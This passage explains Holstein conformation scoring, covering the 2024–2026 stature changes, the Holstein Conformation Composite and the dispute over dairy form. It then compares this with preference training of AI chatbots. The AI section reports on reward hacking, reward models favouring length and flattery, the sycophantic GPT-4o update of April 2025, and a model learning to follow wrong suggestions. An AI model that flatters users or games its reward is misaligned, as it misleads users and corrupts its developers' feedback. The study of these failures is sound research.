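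Despite these measures, the breed did not stay near 56 inches, the middle of Holstein Association USA's stature scale. In 2023 Jeffrey Bewley measured cows for the association and found that they were taller on average, and varied more in height, than the scale allowed for. The association therefore moved the scale from 51–61 inches to 55–65 in December 2024. A 60-inch cow would have scored 45 for stature in November but 25 in December, although linear scores are supposed to keep their meaning when ideals change.

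Since May 2026, 60 inches has also been the ideal height. Taller cows lose marks on a sliding scale in the front end and capacity section, which makes up 15 per cent of the final score. A 65-inch cow loses 8 marks in that section, so her final score falls by 8 × 0.15, or 1.2 points.

That deduction can lower a cow's grade only if her score is near the bottom of that grade. The invented cow whose marks added up to 85.4 had 84 for front end and capacity. If she were 65 inches tall and that mark fell to 76, her final score would be 84.2, and she would be "Good Plus" instead of "Very Good". A tall cow can make up the 1.2 points with three more marks for her udder, or six more for dairy strength.

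The penalty is probably smaller than the advantage tall cows have had. In Dechow's data from the late 1990s, the correlation between stature and final score was 0.36. If the standard deviation is 4 points for final score and 2 inches for height, which is close to the spread that ICAR recommends for a linear scale, each extra inch would go with 0.36 × 4 / 2, or 0.72 points of final score. Five extra inches would go with 3.6 points, and the new penalty would offset a third of that.

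This estimate is rough because the association has reduced the reward for height since those cows were scored. Part of the advantage also came from features that tend to accompany height, such as a high rear udder, which the rule does not target. Still, the rule looks like a mild deterrent. With the same assumed spread, fewer than one cow in a hundred would be 65 inches or taller, and most tall cows would lose less than the full 8 marks. The effect on bulls will also take time, since a bull's PTAT includes daughters scored under the old rules.

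The association has no similar rule for sharpness. Classifiers already score body condition for research on the same visit, so the association could deduct marks from cows that are too thin for their stage of lactation. This would be harder to apply fairly than a height limit, because classifiers judge condition by eye and it changes within weeks, whereas they can measure height with a stick and get nearly the same result a month later.

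### A composite that penalizes extremes

In August 2026 the association went further and published an official evaluation, the Holstein Conformation Composite (HCC), which combines 18 linear traits of a bull's daughters and sets a target for each. It began with farmers on two of the association's committees, who wanted a better definition of the ideal modern cow, according to *Finding Balanced Holstein Confirmation Selection* (2026), an article by the semen company Select Sires with the two geneticists behind the composite. The geneticists analysed more than a million cows and about 150 genetic correlations, roughly one for every pair of the 18 traits.

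The geneticists complained that breeders had treated more of a trait as always better. Selection for straighter hind legs had eventually produced legs that were too straight, and selection for shorter teats had produced teats too short to milk easily. Cows may also have become larger than the most efficient size. The geneticists did not include dairy form among their examples.

The composite therefore gives each trait an optimum and a penalty that grows with the square of the distance from it:

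penalty = weight × (STA − optimum)²

The table applies this formula to three traits, using the weights and optima in Graham and Bewley. They don't explain how the association scales the penalties into a final value, so only the relative sizes of the penalties matter.

| Trait | Weight | Optimum STA | Penalty at −1 | At 0 | At +1 | At +2 | At +3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stature | 15% | −1.5 | 4 | 34 | 94 | 184 | 304 |
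| Strength | 9% | +1.5 | 56 | 20 | 2 | 2 | 20 |
| Dairy form | 4% | +1.0 | 16 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 16 |

Height matters most by far. The penalty a bull of average stature receives for his daughters' height is more than eight times the penalty a bull of average dairy form receives for his daughters' lack of sharpness. The six frame traits have 42 per cent of the weight, the eight udder traits 38 per cent and the four feet and leg traits 22 per cent. These add up to 102 per cent, presumably because of rounding.

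The traits are correlated, so their weights don't simply rank their importance. Cows with high, wide rear udders tend to be tall, so a formula that rewards such udders must also penalize height to keep cows the same size. Graham and Bewley warn that a trait may have a small weight because other traits already account for it.

Few bulls can come close to all the optima. Stature and strength had a genetic correlation of 0.73 in Dechow's data, so bulls with strong daughters usually have tall ones. The composite asks for strength 1.5 units above average and stature 1.5 below, a gap of 3 units. With that correlation, the difference between the two traits has a standard deviation of √(2 − 2 × 0.73), or 0.73 units, so fewer than one bull in 20,000 would have a gap that wide. The optima are therefore better understood as directions for breeding than as descriptions of available bulls.

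The target for stature is also fairly mild. A bull passes on half his genes, so if heights vary by about 2 inches, daughters of a bull at −1.5 should be only about an inch shorter than average. Graham and Bewley say they want a moderate cow, not a short one.

The ideal cow's strength makes her slightly heavier than average, even though she is shorter. Putting the composite's optima into the 2016 formula for the body weight composite gives 0.23 × (−1.5) + 0.72 × 1.5 + 0.17 × 0.5 − 0.47 × 1.0, or +0.35 units. The top 1 per cent of bulls on the new composite average +0.48, against −0.17 for all bulls on sale. At $57 a unit, Net Merit would deduct about $20 from a bull that matched the breed association's ideal exactly. USDA's economists and the association's breeders both want shorter cows but disagree about how sturdy they should be.

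### How well the composite predicts survival

Among the 4,375 bulls whose semen was on sale in April 2026, the composite had correlations of 0.22 with productive life, 0.10 with livability, 0.12 with daughter pregnancy rate and 0.13 with cow conception rate. PTAT was negatively correlated with productive life and livability.

These relationships are weak, with the composite accounting for about 5 per cent of the variation among these bulls in productive life and 1 per cent in livability. A farmer who bought semen only from the top 5 per cent of bulls on the composite could expect them to average about 0.45 standard deviations above the list's mean for productive life and 0.2 for livability. Selecting directly on the two survival evaluations would improve survival far more. The composite is more useful to breeders who would select on conformation anyway, because it lets them do so without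 choosing shorter-lived cows.

The correlations are also not an independent test, because the association's staff set the weights by checking them against longevity records in its own database and then reported correlations from the same breed's current evaluations. Semen companies' choice of bulls could also have distorted the figures, as it could for PTAT. A fairer test would measure how long the daughters of high-ranking bulls survive after 2026.

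Bulls were moving towards the composite's ideal before the composite existed. The median value rises from 0.58 for bulls born in 2015 to 1.51 for those born in 2025. Some of this rise may come from the formula, which squares every deviation and so gives better scores to bulls with no extreme predictions. Young bulls' evaluations are less certain and so tend to be closer to average.

Breeders can use the composite without giving up a high type score. Its top 1 per cent of bulls average +1.48 for PTAT, compared with +0.81 for the whole list. But every bull with a PTAT above +2.79 ranks in the bottom half on the composite, including the bull with the highest PTAT on the list, +3.92.

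### The argument over dairy form

The optimum of +1.0 for dairy form means the composite favours bulls whose daughters are sharper than average. In 2004 Dechow and colleagues had advised a negative weight instead, because sharp cows took longer to conceive. Virginia Cooperative Extension (2005) quoted a similar argument from a paper in the *Journal of Dairy Science*, that selection for yield, perhaps made worse by selection for angularity, had produced cows that burn more body fat in early lactation and never fully replace it.

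Virginia Cooperative Extension also linked this research to the penalty on dairy form in what was then the new TPI, so the association must have adopted the penalty by March 2005. In 2020 it dropped the penalty and so stopped discouraging extremes in dairy form, even though it was worried about extremes in another trait. Holstein Association USA's *The Pulse* (2020) explains that the same revision gave the side view of the rear legs an intermediate optimum because legs might be getting too straight.

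Many breeders believe sharpness is a problem only in weak cows. Halbach presented the 2009 card as favoring cows with open bodies and enough substance to stay healthy through several high-yielding lactations. On this view, the thin cows in the geneticists' data were sharp but weak, and breeders should breed for strength as well as sharpness.

Dechow's correlations give this some support for body condition, which had a genetic correlation of 0.69 with strength and −0.72 with dairy form. If strength and dairy form are uncorrelated, a bull at the composite's optimum for both would be about 0.3 genetic standard deviations above average for body condition (1.5 × 0.69 − 1.0 × 0.72). If they have a moderate negative correlation, he would be about 0.2 above average. In both cases, his daughters should be slightly fatter than average, despite being sharper.

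The argument is weaker for fertility, because dairy form was still linked to days open after adjustment for body condition. A bull with strong, well-fleshed daughters could therefore still pass on slow conception if those daughters were sharp, unless the link arose because classifiers were partly judging fat when they scored dairy form. Nobody seems to have tested this by comparing sharp, strong cows with round, strong cows that give the same amount of milk.

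Breeders can also point to lifetime production. Holstein Association USA's *Conformation Matters* reports that the quarter of cows with the highest final scores gave 13,389 pounds more milk over their lives, adjusted for fat and protein, than the lowest quarter. At $20 per hundred pounds, that is worth $2,678. The Bullvine adds that the top quarter spent 142 more days in milk. Dividing the extra milk by the extra days gives 94 pounds a day, about what a good American Holstein produces, so the extra days could account for most of the difference. If owners kept high-scoring cows longer for their looks, that would produce the same pattern. The $2,678 also doesn't subtract the cost of feed. It is based on the whole final score, which gives heavy weight to udders, rather than on dairy form.

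The composite is a compromise between breeders and geneticists. It favors dairy form, as breeders wanted, but it also meets the geneticists' concerns by giving dairy form a small weight, giving strength a larger one, and limiting how much dairy form is rewarded. Read literally, the formula penalizes a bull at +3 for dairy form as much as a bull at −1, so breeders can no longer assume that the sharpest bull is best. It should encourage little further sharpness among leading bulls, because those at the top of the TPI ranking in 2017 averaged about +0.95, almost exactly the optimum of +1, although the association has since reset the average from which it measures.

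But the composite still gives extra credit for looking milky, and the geneticists' main point is that a breeder who already has evaluations for milk has no reason to do this. Select Sires suggests using the composite with an index such as TPI or Net Merit, both of which already reward milk. Graham and Bewley report how the whole composite correlates with survival, but not how survival changes with dairy form alone, so their figures can't show whether +1.0 is a better target than 0 or −1.

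This choice would change a bull's ranking only modestly. If the association moved the optimum from +1 to −1, a bull at +1 would go from no penalty to one of 16, about half the penalty that a bull of average stature already gets for his daughters' height.

A more lasting problem is that the optimum is relative to the breed average. If Holsteins become sharper and the association keeps the target at +1.0 after resetting the average, the ideal cow will become sharper too. The 60-inch ideal for height does not drift in this way. Graham and Bewley acknowledge that the ideal STA changes with each reset and say that the association may revise the optima as it collects more data.

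### What remains in use

The composite has not replaced any of the existing measures. Classifiers still mark dairy strength and the other four sections, cows still receive a final score, and the association still publishes PTAT, so owners have the same reason as before to want a high rating.

PTAT also counts towards TPI, with 8 per cent of the weight in the 2020 formula. By late 2026 the association does not seem to have announced whether it will add the composite to TPI or replace PTAT with it. PTAT and the composite are not interchangeable, since their correlation among the bulls on sale is only 0.15. TPI has a correlation of 0.23 with the composite and −0.15 with PTAT, even though the formula rewards PTAT directly and does not include the composite.

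## AI training: raters who reward length, polish and flattery

A bull's PTAT predicts the marks classifiers will give his daughters. AI developers build a similar predictor of how people will rate a chatbot's answers, then train the chatbot to score well on it. According to the RLHF Book course lecture *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, they use this method, called preference training, for questions with no right answer, such as which of two explanations is clearer.

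### How preference training works

The usual procedure has four steps:

1. A language model writes two or more answers to the same request.
2. Raters compare the answers and choose the best. They may be hired workers, ordinary users or other AI models.
3. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict the raters' choices. It gives every answer a score.
4. The language model answers more requests, and the developers adjust it so that high-scoring kinds of answer become more likely.

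Some developers skip the reward model and adjust the language model directly on the raters' choices. Those who use one usually fit its scores to the choices with this formula:

probability that raters prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Equal scores mean an even chance, and a lead of one point means a 73 per cent chance.

The scores reflect raters' habits as well as their judgment. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) examined 2,500 pairs of answers from a data set widely used to develop reward models. When only one answer in a pair was laid out as a list, people had chosen it 65.5 per cent of the time. A reward model that had learned only this preference would score a list ln(0.655 / 0.345), or 0.64 points, higher than an answer in another format, whatever the list contained.

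The fourth step can greatly amplify this mild preference. Developers usually penalize the language model for drifting too far from its original behaviour. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard formula, in which a bonus multiplies the odds of an answer by e^(bonus/β), where β is the strength of that penalty. Suppose lists and prose are equally good, the model initially uses lists in a fifth of its answers, and β is 0.2. The bonus then multiplies the odds of a list by about 25, so the trained model uses lists in 86 per cent of its answers, although raters chose them only about two times in three.

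*I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a study of a verbal tic in research papers, reviews several rater biases that researchers had found by 2025. Chatbots' answers grew longer because raters preferred long ones, and length accounted for much of the measured gain from preference training. Raters and reward models also favoured lists, bold text, emojis and answers that matched the user's own views. In reward hacking, a model earns a high score without doing what its developers wanted. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes exploiting writing style, above all length, as the most common form.

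### What raters and reward models favour

In late 2023, researchers asked people around the world how much they cared about qualities such as factuality, helpfulness and safety in an AI model's answers. The participants then sent requests to several models and rated each answer from 1 to 100. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) used 29,347 of these ratings, from 1,396 people, to find which features of an answer went with a high rating. It compared answers to the same request and adjusted for which model wrote them. The table shows how the rating changed when a feature rose by one standard deviation.

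| Feature of the answer | Change in rating |
|---|---|
| Length | +5.6 points |
| Similarity to the request | +3.7 |
| Lists and headings | +1.9 |
| Coherence | +1.6 |
| Words of caution | +0.1 |
| Refusals and disclaimers | −2.1 |

Length had the strongest link with ratings, although the researchers had not asked about it in the survey. Participants tended to see longer answers as more factual and informative. Some of those answers may have deserved their higher ratings, since a longer answer has room for more information, and the researchers had no independent measure of quality.

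Bharadwaj and colleagues isolated five surface features: length, lists, jargon, vagueness and flattery. For each feature, they took 100 questions and had an AI model produce two versions of each answer that differed mainly in that feature. Three people, four reward models and three AI judges, including GPT-4o, compared each pair.

The AI raters chose the inflated version in more than 60 per cent of cases and disagreed with the majority of people in 39.4 per cent. On jargon and vagueness, the reward models disagreed with people more often than the 50 per cent or so expected by chance. When the features stood alone, people were slightly less likely to choose answers that contained them (an average correlation of −0.12), while a reward model was more likely to do so (+0.36). The AI judges also chose the more flattering answer 75 to 85 per cent of the time, compared with about 50 per cent for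 people. The researchers tested models available in early 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

People do favour flattery when it concerns their own conduct. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49 per cent more often than other people did. In one experiment, 800 people each discussed a real quarrel of their own with either a sycophantic chatbot (one that agrees or flatters excessively) or a non-sycophantic one. Those who talked to the sycophantic chatbot came away feeling 25 per cent more in the right and 10 per cent less willing to apologize or make amends than the others.

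Participants also trusted the sycophantic chatbot more and rated the quality of its answers higher, by about 9 per cent in the preprint of the same title (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025). A developer who trained a model on these ratings would reward the answers that made people less willing to repair a quarrel. However, the experiment measured people's intentions straight after the conversation, not whether they later apologized.

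### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model it offered in ChatGPT. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes how the update went wrong. Among other changes, OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. These ratings are useful because a thumbs-down usually means something has gone wrong, but users can also favour answers that agree with them. In an early assessment, OpenAI said it believed the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It gave no figures for how much each change contributed.

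The updated chatbot flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's checks before the release had not revealed this. The automatic test results looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the release process included no specific test for sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because of the trial users' approval, even though it had trained the model partly on users' approval.

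By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear, and OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It then started adding tests for sycophancy to its release process and committed to holding back a model that behaves badly even if users like it. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the rollback, the company promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight when it uses feedback.

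### Correcting one feature at a time

Developers can try to remove a bias from the reward model. Bharadwaj and colleagues took pairs of answers in which neither answer had a given fault, had an AI model add the fault to the one raters had rejected, and retrained the reward models on the new pairs. The reward models' disagreement with the human majority fell from 39.4 to 32.5 per cent, and they did as well as before on a general test.

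Most of the improvement was in vagueness and jargon, where disagreement fell by 22.8 and 17.1 percentage points respectively. For length it fell by only 3.4 points. Disagreement rose from 12.6 to 17.3 per cent for lists and from 40.6 to 44.4 per cent for flattery. The researchers attributed these increases to overcorrection, since the reward models had not originally favoured lists or flattery more than people did.

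A more direct remedy is to subtract points for length. Lamparth and colleagues did this while training a small language model, taking off up to 8 points for every 100 tokens (words or pieces of words). They ran the training four times at each penalty strength.

| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Confidence the model expressed, from 0 to 1 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
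| Correct answers to open-ended factual questions | 56% | 41% |

The penalty on length made the model's answers a sixth shorter, as intended, but it also made the model more confident and less accurate. The model's score on a multiple-choice test did not change, so a developer who checked only length and that test would have judged the penalty a success. One likely reason for the extra confidence is that expressing doubt takes words, which the penalty discourages.

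Lamparth and colleagues also reviewed 30 published corrections for biases in preference training. None came with enough evidence to show that it removed one bias without strengthening another. The researchers recommend testing a model's answers after it has been trained with the corrected reward, and measuring length, confidence and sycophancy together.

### The comparison with cattle scoring

Nobody seems to have compared AI raters with dairy judges in print, but several writers have come close. *Selective breeding as an alternate analogy for gradient*, a post on the forum LessWrong, likens AI training to dog breeding. *Conjuring An Evolution To Serve You*, an earlier forum essay, mentions the rise in American milk yields and warns that farmers who breed from the hens that lay most may get bullies that peck the others. *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*, a scholarly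 article, proposes that a single mechanism makes proxies fail in fields from education to machine learning. The comparison with dairy judging is an analogy, so Holstein records are not evidence about how language models behave.

| | Dairy cattle | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| What people want | Plenty of milk from healthy, fertile cows | Correct and useful answers |
| Visible sign | A sharp, lean, open-ribbed look | Length, lists, confidence, agreement |
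| Who scores | Judges and classifiers | Hired raters, users, AI judges |
| Prediction of the scores | PTAT | Reward model |
| What the scores influence | Which bulls farmers use | How the model answers |
| Where harm appears | Records of fertility and disease | Factual tests, experiments on users |

A cow's sharpness was a fair guide to her milk yield, and an answer's length can be a fair guide to how much it contains. Problems arose when people rewarded sharpness or length for its own sake. The usual checks could not reveal these problems, because ICAR's procedures test whether classifiers agree with one another, and OpenAI's user tests measured whether people liked the update. Geneticists found the harm to cows only when they compared classifiers' scores with breeding and disease records.

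Under the 1994 scorecard, thin cows lost about as many marks for weakness as they gained for sharpness. OpenAI's main reward signal seems to have restrained sycophancy in a similar way until the update weakened that signal. Corrections have also had side effects in both fields. USDA marks bulls down for heavier daughters to save feed, which also rewards bulls for siring thinner cows. Similarly, the penalty on length produced a more confident model.

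The closest published comparison is *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026), which studies traits that spread during training even though nobody rewards them. It quotes Darwin's warning that a breeder who selects for one peculiarity will almost certainly change other parts of the animal, and cites a Soviet experiment in which foxes bred only for tameness developed floppy ears and spotted coats. It does not mention cattle or judging by eye.

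Their main result is that the Price equation, which biologists use to describe natural selection, also describes AI training. For a trait that anyone can read off the answer itself, such as its length, the equation is:

change in the average trait = Cov(ω, s)

Here s is the amount of the trait in an answer, ω is the factor by which a training step multiplies that answer's probability, and Cov is the covariance, which is positive when s and ω tend to rise together. Suppose half of a model's answers are long, and one step makes long answers 1.1 times as likely and short ones 0.9 times as likely. If s is 1 for a long answer and 0 for a short one, the covariance is 0.5 × 1.1 − 0.5, or 0.05, and the share of long answers rises from 50 to 55 per cent. The share would rise by the same amount if the developer rewarded only correctness and long answers became 1.1 times as likely because they were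 correct more often.

The breeders' formula for correlated response follows the same logic, since a trait changes if it is correlated with what breeders select. But the Price equation holds for any population whose members become more or less common, so it is not evidence that cows and chatbots go wrong for the same reasons. It also describes changes after they happen and does not predict them.

Soubki and colleagues tested the idea by training a very small language model on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each question came with an answer supposedly suggested by another person, and the model earned a reward only for being correct. When the suggestions were right 10 or 25 per cent of the time, the model learned to ignore them. When they were right 75 or 90 per cent of the time, the trained model followed almost every wrong suggestion in two of three training runs. The same happened in one of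 three runs at 50 per cent. When trained without suggestions, the model answered 99 per cent of the test questions correctly, so it was capable of the arithmetic.

This experiment resembles selecting cows for milk more than judging them. Its reward was an accurate record of correctness, and no rater favored agreement. Researchers who bred cows for yield also got thinner, more angular animals without using judges. Replacing raters with accurate records would therefore not be enough to prevent this kind of side effect.

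### Where the comparison fails

The harm to cattle builds up slowly because breeders can choose only among existing animals, and a generation takes years. Selecting on dairy form would add only about two days open per generation. In AI training, developers adjust the model's internal numbers directly, in whatever direction raises the score. The arithmetic model learned to follow wrong suggestions within one training run of 1,600 questions.

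Training can also teach a chatbot to match a reward model's mistakes, even when no human rater made them. The reward models that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested favoured jargon and vagueness more than people did. A chatbot trained on their scores would learn to use both, whereas a cow's skeleton does not change in response to a classifier's errors.

The same directness makes mistakes easier to undo. OpenAI restored its earlier model in about a day, while the Irish herd took around a decade to become measurably less angular. The LessWrong post argues that developers should be able to remove unwanted behaviour far more efficiently than dog breeders can. This is plausible for faults they know about, but OpenAI released its update without a test for flattery.

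Sharpness and late conception are linked in a cow's biology, so breeders can weaken the link only by finding bulls that are exceptions to it. Correct and flattering answers have no comparable link, so AI developers can often separate the two by changing the examples or the reward. In the arithmetic experiment, making the suggestions less reliable was enough to separate them.

Dairy judges worked from a written ideal, the scorecard. Anyone could read what it rewarded and what it left out, and the breed associations could change it by a vote. AI developers have written ideals too, and OpenAI's already discouraged sycophancy, but users who click thumbs-up or thumbs-down are not following it. Developers must infer what such raters reward from thousands of choices. Asking raters which general qualities they value hardly helps, since Chen and colleagues found that people's stated priorities did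 not predict how much weight they gave to length. Specific complaints were more informative, as people who had asked for shorter answers in other conversations gave length less weight.

Breeders also had milk records, which eventually made the visual sign unnecessary. Developers can similarly check answers in mathematics and run tests on computer code. For much of what people ask a chatbot, developers have only the rating. If someone asks for advice about a quarrel, the equivalent of a fertility record would be whether the two people made up, and the developer would rarely find that out.
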